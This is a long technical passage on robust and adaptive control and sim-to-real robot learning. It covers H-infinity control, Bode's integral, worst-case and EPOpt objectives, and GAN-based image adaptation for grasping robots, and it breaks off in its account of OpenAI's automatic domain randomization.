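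H-infinity control turns the small-gain condition into a design method by finding the controller that minimizes the peak of a weighted gain, such as $|WT|$, over all frequencies. The result can be too cautious when a system has several separate sources of error, because the condition also allows for combinations that can't occur. Suppose an error in the first motor affects only the second motor's signal, with a gain of 10, and nothing feeds back the other way. If each motor has its own independent error, there is no loop, so no error of any size causes instability. The small-gain condition still limits the errors to 0.1, because it allows for an impossible error that carries the second signal back to the first motor. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, which measures the smallest destabilizing error with the correct structure and shows that none exists in this example.

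### An example with one unknown number

A system with one state variable shows how a controller can handle every plant in the designer's set and still fail. Let

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad u(t) = -k\,x(t)$$

where $a$ can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7 and the designer chooses $k$. Each step multiplies the deviation by $a-k$, so the system is stable when this factor is between −1 and 1. With $k = 1.2$, the factor stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Even in the worst case, the deviation halves at every step and falls below 1% of its starting size in seven steps.

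Now suppose that measurements reach the controller one step late, which the designer's model leaves out. The system becomes $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-1)$, and its behaviour depends on the two roots of

$$z^2 - az + k = 0$$

The system is stable only if both roots are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Their product is $k$, so with $k = 1.2$ at least one root has magnitude larger than 1, whatever the value of $a$. The deviation oscillates and grows by about 10% per step. Testing the controller on a thousand values of $a$ without the delay would not have revealed this instability.

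With $k = 0.9$, the system is stable for every $a$ in the range, with or without the delay. With the delay, both roots have size $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. Without the delay, however, the deviation shrinks more slowly than before. The worst factor is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the deviation can take 21 steps to fall below 1%. A designer who knew that the delay might occur could choose $k \approx 0.80$, which limits the worst factor to about 0.90 in both cases.

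### Bode's integral

The engineer Hendrik Bode had shown decades before Doyle's paper that feedback has a built-in cost. Let $S = 1/(1+PC)$. At each frequency, $|S|$ is the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance, so values below 1 are an improvement and values above 1 make things worse. If the combined response $PC$ falls off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in physical machines, then

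$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k)$$

where the $p_k$ are the unstable modes of $PC$ and $\mathrm{Re}(p_k)$ is the rate at which each one grows. If there are none, the integral is zero, and any reduction of disturbances at some frequencies comes with amplification at others. Doyle's plant has two modes that grow at rate 1, so with a stable controller the integral is $2\pi$ and amplification outweighs reduction. If feedback can act only up to 10 radians per second, it multiplies disturbances in that band by at least $e^{2\pi/10}$, or 1.87, on (geometric) average.

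Amplification also makes the loop fragile. The distance of $PC$ from −1, the value at which the loop sustains its own oscillation, is $1/|S|$. Where $|S|$ is 10, an error of 0.1 in $PC$ can make the system unstable. A designer can therefore move the fragility to frequencies where the model is accurate, but can't remove it. LQR's guaranteed margins avoid this limit only by assuming that sensors and motors respond instantly. In a 1989 lecture quoted by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), Gunter Stein called understanding such limits "an essential element in all engineering."

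### Worst case, average and worst fraction

Robust control and domain randomization both use a set of plants, but where domain randomization maximizes the average score, worst-case design maximizes the lowest score over the set $\Xi$ of possible parameter values:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\; J_{\mathcal{M}(\xi)}(\pi)$$

Robust Markov decision processes bring the worst case into reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the reward for each action and the probabilities of what happens next. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published robust versions in 2005. They replace each probability distribution with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ and calculate the value $V$ of each state from the worst member:

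$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. This calculation finds the worst distribution separately for each state and action, which keeps it manageable but can make the policy too cautious. For example, it can treat a floor as slippery wherever a robot needs grip and sticky wherever it needs to slide, although a real floor may have the same friction everywhere.

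An average has the opposite weakness, since it can hide failures in rarely sampled simulators. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, proposed a compromise, which maximizes the average score over only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of the simulators:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[\,J_{\mathcal{M}(\xi)}(\pi)\;\big|\;J_{\mathcal{M}(\xi)}(\pi)\le y_\epsilon\,\big]$$

The threshold $y_\epsilon$ is the score below which a fraction $\epsilon$ of the simulators fall. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives ordinary domain randomization, and letting $\epsilon$ approach 0 gives the worst case.

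The one-variable system shows the difference. Suppose that 90% of the training simulators have $a = 0.7$ and 10% have $a = 1.7$, and that the cost is the squared deviation left after one step from $x = 1$, which is $(a-k)^2$. The three objectives then select different controllers:

| Objective | Best $k$ | Size of factor at $a=0.7$ | Size of factor at $a=1.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
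| Worst half ($\epsilon=0.5$) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Optimizing the average favours the common plant, and the resulting controller nearly loses stability on the rare one. If the unmodeled delay is present, the worst-case controller is the only one of the three that fails. These results depend on the numbers chosen, but a worst-case design protects only against the cases the designer included.

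Rajeswaran and colleagues tested their method on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its body mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Each policy update began with 240 simulated runs, each with its own parameters. The first 100 updates used all the runs, and the last 100 used only the lowest-scoring fraction $\epsilon$, because discarding the higher-scoring runs from the start made learning unstable. They then tested the policies across a grid of parameter values. A score above about 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole run without falling.

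| Training | Mean score | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 646 |
| $\epsilon = 1$ (all runs) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

Moving from one simulator to many made the largest difference. Concentrating on the worst tenth of runs then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. Narrowing this to the worst twentieth lowered both, perhaps because each update then had only 12 runs to learn from.

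In another test, the researchers kept the body mass fixed during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when they also varied mass. They describe this as robustness to unmodeled effects, but it is a mild case because the simulator modeled mass and only its value was wrong. They ran all these tests in simulation.

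A policy can also stop when conditions are too unfamiliar. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies policies that imitate an expert and may face arbitrarily different dynamics. If the new situations never occurred in the demonstrations, no amount of training data determines what the expert would do there. The method compares the policy with others that fit the demonstrations equally well, and stops the policy at the first disagreement. It needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, but not the expert's actions.

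### Adaptive controllers and unmodeled dynamics

If the range of $a$ in the one-variable system is wider than 2, no fixed $k$ works, because $a-k$ can't stay between −1 and 1 at both ends of the range. An adaptive controller can still succeed. Without noise, it can calculate $a$ after one step as $(x(1)-u(0))/x(0)$ and then choose a suitable $k$. The same principle is used by neural policies that infer a robot's dynamics, which a later section covers.

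In the 1970s, control theorists proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for every plant of a given form. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed how much these proofs depended on that form. Their controller adjusted two gains, one on the reference signal (the target for the output) and one on the measured output. They designed it for a simple plant with transfer function $2/(s+1)$, which takes about a second to respond. The simulated plant also had a faster component, $229/(s^2+30s+229)$, which delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds.

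| Reference signal | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | unstable after slow drift |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | unstable after slow drift |

At 16.1 radians per second, the unmodeled component brings the total lag to 180 degrees, so corrections arrive exactly out of step and reinforce the error. The drift instead comes from how the controller adjusts its gains, changing each at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by a measured signal. A sinusoidal disturbance appears in both, so the product contains the square of a sine wave, which averages one half instead of zero and keeps pushing the gain in one direction. The output looks settled for a long time, until the gain reaches a value where the unmodeled component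 makes the system unstable. Halving the disturbance makes this take four times as long but does not prevent it.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. The constant reference is part of the problem, however. It can determine only one combination of the two gains, so they can drift together. A strong, slowly varying reference determines both. Later designs also limit how far the gains can move. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used such a limit in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodeled dynamics for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

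An adaptive controller had already contributed to a fatal crash. On November 15, 1967, the third X-15, a NASA rocket plane, went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The accelerations incapacitated the pilot, Major Michael Adams, who died. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA analysis, this was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system. The MH-96 system was designed to keep its gain as high as possible without causing sustained oscillation. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the gain stayed too high, and it pitched violently and broke up.

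In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the MH-96. They also designed a replacement controller with a proof of stability, which the MH-96 lacked. The MH-96 was older than the algorithms that Rohrs and colleagues studied, and it adjusted its gain by a different rule, so the crash is not an example of the same drift.

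### Comparing the methods on the regulator problem

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared domain randomization and robust control mathematically. They used a version of LQR that advances in discrete steps and has unknown matrices $A$ and $B$. An engineer runs $N$ experiments with random commands, estimates the matrices, and calculates a region that very probably contains the true values. Three methods then use this information:

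- Certainty equivalence designs the best controller for the estimate, as if it were exact.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over values drawn uniformly from the region.
- Robust control minimizes the worst excess cost in the region, compared with the best controller for each set of values.

With plenty of data, domain randomization is as efficient as certainty equivalence: the excess cost of both on the real system shrinks in proportion to $\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$, the fastest rate that any method can achieve. The matrix $H$ describes how sensitive the cost is to errors in each parameter, and $F$ describes how much one experiment reveals about them. The bound for robust control is $d_\theta\|HF^{-1}\|/N$, where $d_\theta$ is the number of parameters, which counts every parameter as if it were as harmful as the worst one. With ten parameters, one contributing 1 and the others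 0.1 each, the first expression gives $1.9/N$ and the second $10/N$. Fujinami and colleagues believe that robust control really is less efficient, but they have not proved that it can't do better than its bound.

With little data, certainty equivalence can fail completely. In one of their examples, the true system has $a = 1.05$, the estimate is 1.01, and the objective heavily penalizes control effort. The best controller for the estimate uses a gain of only 0.0424, so the deviation on the true system grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step. Robust control avoids this as long as its uncertainty region for $a$ includes the true value and stays between 0.3 and 1.8.

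In simulations of a three-variable system, repeated 500 times, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As data accumulated, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. It also beat certainty equivalence with little data on a simulated nonlinear pendulum. The theory does not yet explain this advantage with little data, because the proven bound on how much data domain randomization needs is worse than the one for certainty equivalence.

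Averaging works well here partly because an unstable system has infinite cost in this problem. If a controller fails to stabilize even a small share of the sampled systems, its average cost is infinite, so averaging rules it out much as a worst-case objective would. In most robot training, a fall ends the episode and reduces the reward by only a limited amount, so a policy that falls in a few simulators can still have the best average reward.

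Domain randomization also requires a much easier optimization than the robust design, even for linear systems. It needs only repeated small improvements to the controller, and this procedure extends to nonlinear systems.

The proofs assume that the real system obeys the model's equations for some values in the region. Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when the equations are wrong, as with the missing delay in the one-variable system.

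## Google's grasping robots and the gap between rendered and real images

A robot that works from camera images must also handle the difference between rendered images and photographs. Google encountered this problem with robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which a policy trained in simulation succeeded in 99% of simulated grasps but only 21% of real ones. Training on real grasps avoids the problem, but collecting them is slow. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) used between 6 and 14 robot arms over two months to record 800,000 attempts. Google's researchers reduced the need for real grasps with domain adaptation, mostly by altering images so that simulated and real ones looked alike. The main alternative was to randomize the simulator's appearance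 and use no real images.

### Training on random textures

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used only crude renderings to train networks to locate an object on a table from a single colour image. Every surface had a random flat colour, a gradient between two colours, or a checker pattern. They also randomized the lights, the camera's position and angle, and up to ten other objects on the table.

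The real-world test used 480 webcam images of eight simple shapes. The networks' error in locating an object was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. In the real images, it averaged about 1.0 centimetre for an object on its own and 1.6 centimetres when another object partly hid it. Using these estimates and standard motion-planning software, a robot picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts in clutter. The task was easier than general grasping because each network looked for one known shape on a table of fixed height.

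Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell considerably with fewer than 1,000 textures. Without other objects on the table during training, the error in cluttered real scenes was 7.2 centimetres even with random textures, compared with 1.8 for the full method. Keeping the camera fixed raised the error for a lone object from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, while leaving out image noise made almost no difference.

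Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, had used a similar approach to fly a small drone through corridors using a single camera. For each direction in a 41-by-41 grid over the image, a network predicted how well the drone would stay clear of obstacles, and the drone flew in the best direction. They trained the network in nine simulated hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture. In one university building, the real drone flew 164 metres with six collisions. In another, with narrower corridors and glossy walls, it flew 55 metres with four. It also crashed into a glass door that reflected the hallway, a kind of obstacle the simulator did not contain.

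Sadeghi and Levine then compared simulators on a simpler task, marking the free space in 620 real images. A network trained in the randomized hallways did better than one trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of a hallway in one of the test buildings. The comparison was uneven because the randomized simulator had nine hallways and the reconstruction had one. But a network trained in the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lighting also did worse, so the varied appearance itself helped.

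### Aligning features with a domain classifier

Domain adaptation uses images from the real robot, though it doesn't need to know what they show. In feature-level adaptation, training changes a network's features, the numbers computed in its inner layers, until they no longer reveal whether an image is simulated or real. Google used a method from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns the image into features. A label predictor uses them for the actual task, such as predicting whether a grasp will succeed. A domain classifier uses the same features to estimate the probability $p$ that the image is real. With $d = 1$ for a real image and $d = 0$ for a simulated one, the classifier's loss is

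$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\,d\,\ln p \;-\; (1-d)\,\ln(1-p)$$

If the classifier gives a real image a 0.9 probability of being real, its loss is 0.11. If it cannot tell real images from rendered ones and always outputs 0.5, its loss is 0.69.

Each training step takes some simulated and some real images. It computes the task loss $\mathcal{L}_y$ on images with known outcomes and the domain loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ on all of them. It then updates the parameters of the label predictor ($\theta_y$), the domain classifier ($\theta_d$) and the feature extractor ($\theta_f$):

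$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu\lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_d}$$

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the domain loss. The first two updates improve the predictor and the classifier. The minus sign before $\lambda$ in the last update reverses the classifier's gradient, so the extractor's features become less useful for telling the domains apart but stay useful for the task. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a predictor fitted to simulated images may also work on real ones.

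### Repainting simulated images with GraspGAN

Pixel-level adaptation changes the images themselves. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator $G$ repaints a simulated image $x_s$ and a discriminator $D$ scores how real an image looks. Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues (2017), in *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping*, built a version called GraspGAN. Its discriminator minimizes the first of these expressions, where $x_r$ is a real image, and its generator minimizes the second:

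$$D(G(x_s))^2 + \big(D(x_r)-1\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \big(D(G(x_s))-1\big)^2$$

Training pushes the discriminator to output 0 for repainted images and 1 for real ones, and pushes the generator to produce images that score 1. Each repainted image keeps the grasp outcome from the simulator, so repainting must not move the arm or the objects. Bousmalis and colleagues added penalties for large pixel changes, for losing the outlines of the arm, tray and objects, and for changing the features that the grasping network computes. They also used gradient reversal in the grasping network, so GraspGAN adapted both the images and the network's features.

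The grasping network received a possible movement and images from a camera behind the arm, and predicted the probability of a successful grasp. The researchers trained it on about eight million simulated images and up to 9.4 million real ones, recorded during about a million grasps. They tested each version with 612 real grasps of unfamiliar objects. The table shows success rates by the approximate number of real grasps used in training.

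| Training images | 1 million | 200,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 68% | 65% | 63% | 35% | 31% |
| Real and plain simulated | 74% | 70% | 65% | 58% | 40% |
| Real and randomized simulated | 76% | 70% | 73% | 64% | 51% |
| Real and simulated, aligned features | 76% | 68% | 72% | 62% | 59% |
| GraspGAN | 77% | 74% | 71% | 69% | 60% |

With 20,000 real grasps, GraspGAN matched training on a million real grasps alone. Feature alignment and randomization each reached that level with 100,000, and plain simulated images did so with about 200,000. Each result came from 612 test grasps, so differences of less than about five percentage points could be due to chance. GraspGAN, feature alignment and randomization also normalized simulated and real data separately inside the network, which may explain part of their advantage over mixing plain simulated images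 with real ones.

The simulated objects did not need to be realistic. Simulated grasps of 1,000 random assemblies of blocks gave better results than grasps of 51,300 realistic models of household objects, furniture and vehicles.

In another test, the grasping network was trained without the outcomes of any real grasps. It succeeded in 24% of real grasps after training on plain simulated images, 36% with randomized images and 63% with images repainted by the generator. However, leaving out the outcomes saved little robot time, because the generator had still learned from images of all one million real grasps and the robots had recorded the outcomes automatically.

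### RCAN: one style for simulated and real images

RCAN, the method of James and colleagues, needs no real images to train its generator. During a simulated grasp, the simulator pauses and renders the scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a fixed "canonical" style, with plain colours for the background and tray and a different colour for each section of the arm. The generator learns to turn the random image into the canonical one. Because both images show the same scene, the training program can compare the generator's output with the canonical image pixel by pixel. On the real robot, the generator converts each camera image to the canonical style as if it were another randomized rendering. The policy receives both the converted image and the original.

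James and colleagues trained the policy with QT-Opt, an algorithm that Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had developed on more than 580,000 real grasps. QT-Opt learns a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The robot then searches for the action with the highest value.

Trained without any real grasps, RCAN succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 33% to 37% for policies trained directly on randomized images. James and colleagues suggest that the policy's task is simpler because the generator interprets the varied images.

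The conversion was less accurate around the real gripper. Small errors in the image could look like a held object, so the policy rarely reopened an empty gripper to try again. It resumed doing so after fine-tuning on 5,000 real grasps, perhaps because it could now use the original image.

### RL-CycleGAN: preserving the value of actions

*RL-CycleGAN* (Rao, Harris and colleagues, 2020) returned to making simulated images look real. It builds on CycleGAN, which uses one generator, $G$, to convert simulated images to a real style and another, $F$, to convert real images to a simulated style. Training requires $F(G(x))$ to resemble the original image $x$, so $G$ cannot produce an unrelated photograph. But the pair can still meet this requirement if $G$ changes something important and $F$ changes it back.

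RL-CycleGAN therefore also penalizes changes in the value of actions. It trains one Q-function for simulated-style images, $Q_s$, and one for real-style images, $Q_r$. For a simulated image $x$ and an action $a$, it computes

$$q = Q_s(x,a), \qquad q' = Q_r(G(x),a), \qquad q'' = Q_s(F(G(x)),a)$$

and adds the penalty

$$(q-q')^2 + (q-q'')^2 + (q'-q'')^2$$

A matching penalty applies to real images. Suppose closing the gripper on a can has a value of 0.9, and the generator deletes the can, which lowers the value to 0.1. The first term is then 0.64. A change in the colour of the tray should not affect the value or add any penalty.

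Both teams used the same type of arm and tested on unfamiliar objects. In the table, "recorded" grasps come from earlier policies, and "new" grasps come from the robot running the policy being trained.

| Method | Real grasps for the image generator | Real grasps for the policy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 | 0 | 21% |
| Randomized simulation | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| RCAN | 0 | 0 | 70% |
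| RL-CycleGAN | 580,000 | 0 | 70% |
| Real data only | none needed | 5,000 recorded | 15% |
| RL-CycleGAN | 5,000 | the same 5,000 | 75% |
| Plain simulation | 0 | 5,000 new | 30% |
| Randomized simulation | 0 | 5,000 new | 85% |
| RCAN | 0 | 5,000 new | 91% |
| RL-CycleGAN | 5,000 | the same 5,000, plus 10,000 new | 94% |
| RCAN | 0 | 28,000 new | 94% |
| RL-CycleGAN | 580,000 | the same 580,000 | 94% |
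| Real data only | none needed | 580,000 recorded | 87% |
| Real data only | none needed | 580,000 recorded, 28,000 new | 96% |

RCAN's 70% is more impressive than RL-CycleGAN's result, because RL-CycleGAN's generator had learned from 580,000 real grasps. RL-CycleGAN is more useful when an engineer already has some recordings. With 5,000 of them, it raised success from 15% to 75% without more time on the robot. On a second robot with different bins and objects, RL-CycleGAN reached 72% success with 3,000 recordings, compared with 13% when the researchers mixed the same recordings with unmodified simulation.

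Fine-tuning on 5,000 real grasps, a day's worth, raised the randomized policy's success rate from 37% to 85%, while the policy trained in plain simulation rose only from 21% to 30%. The randomized policy had apparently learned general visual features that adapted quickly to real images. Fine-tuning also reduced repainting's lead over randomization from 33 percentage points to 6.

### How repainting and alignment can fail

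Rao and colleagues show repainted images in which an ordinary GAN deleted objects, added new ones or blurred the gripper's position. Policies trained on the GAN's images succeeded in 29% of real grasps, compared with 61% for CycleGAN, which still occasionally deleted an object.

These errors follow from the training objective, since a discriminator compares collections of images and does not check whether each generated image still shows the original scene. If the gripper is usually full in simulated images and usually empty in real ones, a full gripper is evidence that an image is simulated, and the generator can improve its score by erasing the object.

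*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018) shows the same effect with brain scans. When the researchers raised the share of scans with tumours in the target collection from 0% to 100%, CycleGAN's translations of the same 300 test scans showed tumours more often. A model trained to match the correct output pixel by pixel was the least affected. RCAN has this kind of safeguard because its simulator supplies matched pairs, but no such pairs exist for real photographs.

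The penalty in RL-CycleGAN preserves only the image features that affect its Q-function's values. *RetinaGAN* (Ho, Rao and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a task where the robot had to pick up a particular cup, can or bottle. The Q-function had learned to grasp any object, so turning a can into a bottle might not have changed its values. The paper's own method, also called RetinaGAN, instead requires an object detector to find the same objects before and after repainting. It succeeded in 80% of 90 real grasp attempts, compared with 69% for RL-CycleGAN, though the difference could be partly chance. The detector needed 81,000 labelled real images, but other tasks can reuse it. The same generator also worked for pushing a bottle to a target, with 90% success and no further real data.

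Feature alignment has a different weakness, which is that matching features can have opposite meanings in the two domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example, adapted here to grasping. Simulated inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 lead to success. Real inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 lead to success. Predicting success for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is therefore correct in both domains. Adding 1 to the simulated inputs and subtracting 1 from the real ones spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can separate them. But 0.8 now means success in simulation and failure in reality. For each shifted value, any predictor is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

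The theory behind gradient reversal allows for this. Leaving out terms that depend on the amount of data, Ganin and colleagues start from the bound

$$R_{\text{real}} \;\le\; R_{\text{sim}} + d_{\mathcal{H}} + \beta$$

where $R$ is an error rate, $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ measures how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and $\beta$ is the lowest combined error that any single predictor can achieve on both. Training reduces the first two terms, but in Zhao and colleagues' example it raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1.

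Alignment also causes errors when success is more common in one domain than the other. Suppose that 80% of simulated grasps succeed and 30% of real ones do. If the features have identical distributions in both domains, the predictor forecasts success equally often in each, so its error rates on simulated and real grasps must add up to at least 50%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes alignment methods as "fundamentally flawed" in such cases. Training on real grasps with known outcomes helps because the task loss then penalizes features that indicate different outcomes in the two domains.

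Neither kind of adaptation corrects the simulator's physics. Rao and colleagues note that their method alters one image at a time and leaves errors in the simulated motion unchanged.

### Reconstructed scenes, video models and estimated depth

Engineers can now avoid some repainting of images by building simulated scenes from photographs or scans of real places, as the navigation simulator GASE does. One technique, Gaussian splatting, fits a cloud of small, coloured, translucent blobs to a set of photographs and can render the scene from new viewpoints. The rendered images resemble camera images without repainting, but a basic reconstruction captures one place under one set of lights and contains no masses or friction coefficients. Sadeghi and Levine's result is a reason to vary such scenes too, although reconstruction has improved greatly since 2016.

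A generative video model can also serve as the renderer. The simulator computes the motion and supplies the depth and outline of each object, and the video model fills in materials, lighting and background. This is pixel-level adaptation with a larger generator, and it has the same weakness: the model may change an object or a point of contact. The task is harder for the video model in RoboWorld, described earlier, because it also has to predict the motion.

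Depth images avoid much of the problem because they do not record colour or texture. But real depth cameras can miss readings on shiny and transparent surfaces, as Gao and colleagues mention. Foundation models, which are large pretrained networks, can instead estimate depth from a colour image. This fills in the missing readings, but the estimates may be wrong. In Kadian and colleagues' navigation experiment, which used an older depth estimator, policies with estimated depth did slightly worse on the real robot than policies with measured depth.

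Foundation models can also help choose the randomization range. In *DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model GPT-4V compared rendered images with real photographs and rated the rendered images' realism from 1 to 10. A search program then adjusted the distribution of simulator parameters to raise the rating, with a bonus for variety. Across six tasks with a real robot hand, the policies succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary randomization and 72% without the variety bonus. These results need confirmation, partly because the paper gives two different scores for the strongest competing method. The search also adjusted friction and mass, which are hard to judge from still images.

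## OpenAI's robot hand and automatic domain randomization

Engineers usually choose the randomization ranges for physical parameters by trial and error. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real robot, and ranges that are too wide can make the task too hard to learn. In 2019, OpenAI automated this choice for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. The training program widened a range whenever the policy did well enough at its edge.

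### Pushing a puck with randomized physics

The method grew out of the puck-pushing experiment by Peng and colleagues, who set very wide ranges by hand. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and the puck's friction varied from 0.1 to 5. The researchers did little calibration, and the same commands produced visibly different motions in the real and simulated arms.

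The researchers compared four policies. The first used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. The simulated test used randomized physics for all four.

| What the policy could use | Randomized training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory | yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight observations and actions | yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
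| Current observation only | yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current observation only | no | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Even these few trials clearly show that randomization helps, but the benefit of memory is less certain because the gap between 89% and 70% could be partly chance.

Peng and colleagues also trained LSTM policies with some parameters held fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a constant time between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. Delays and noisy sensors therefore seem to have mattered more than the masses. The randomized policy also succeeded in 91% of attempts with a packet of chips attached to the underside of the real puck.

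### Turning a block in the hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) applied the same approach to the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints moved by tendons. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to within about 23 degrees of a target orientation, and then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets.

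The policy set joint targets about 12 times a second. It received fingertip positions from a motion-capture system, and the block's position and orientation from either the same system or three cameras. The researchers didn't use the hand's touch sensors, because air pressure and temperature affect their readings in ways that are hard to simulate. The reward at each step was the angle by which the block had turned toward the target, plus 5 for reaching it and minus 20 for dropping the block.

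Masses varied by up to 50% in either direction, friction by 30% and the block's size by 5%. The physics engine lacked several known effects, such as slack in the tendons, delayed commands and motion-capture markers that briefly disappear, so the researchers wrote simple models of these and randomized them too. They also pushed the simulated block with small random forces to stand in for anything they had missed.

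The table shows how many targets the real hand reached in a row, over ten trials per policy.

| Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All randomization | 18.8 | 13 |
| Without sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Without varied physical parameters | 3.5 | 2 |
| Without the added effects, such as delay and slack | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 |
| All randomization, but no memory in the policy | 4.7 | 3.5 |

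Leaving out the added effects hurt performance as much as leaving out all variation in masses, friction and other physical parameters. Much of the policy's success therefore depended on engineers noticing what the physics engine lacked. Randomization also increased the simulated practice needed to reach the same performance in simulation from about three years to about 100 years, which took 50 hours on OpenAI's computers.

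The fully randomized policy averaged 43.4 targets in simulation, more than twice its score on the real hand. Some of the remaining failures involved factors missing from the simulation, such as a screw hole in the real hand that sometimes caught an edge of the object. The researchers also tried a ball, but the hand completed only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not randomized any parameters for rolling.

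### How automatic domain randomization works

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the hand-set ranges with automatic domain randomization, or ADR. Each parameter $\lambda_i$ has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, and the program draws its value uniformly between them. At first both limits equal the value that the team estimated from measurements on the real robot, so training starts in a single simulator. The program then repeats these steps:

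1. Draw a value for every parameter from its current range.
2. Pick one parameter at random and set it to its lower or upper limit.
3. Run the policy in this simulator and record how many targets it reaches.
4. After collecting 240 results for the same limit, average them. If the average is 20 or more, move the limit outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inward by the same amount. Otherwise, leave it in place.

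The policy trains on all the simulated episodes, about half of which test a limit in this way, while the rest draw every parameter from its full range.

The program converts the parameters from standardized units into physical ones. For example, it multiplies the cube's default size by $e^{0.15\lambda}$, so a range of −1 to 1 for $\lambda$ covers sizes from 86% to 116% of the default. By the end of training on the block task, the block's width varied from 4.6 to 6.4 centimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

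Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall breadth of the $d$ ranges by their entropy:

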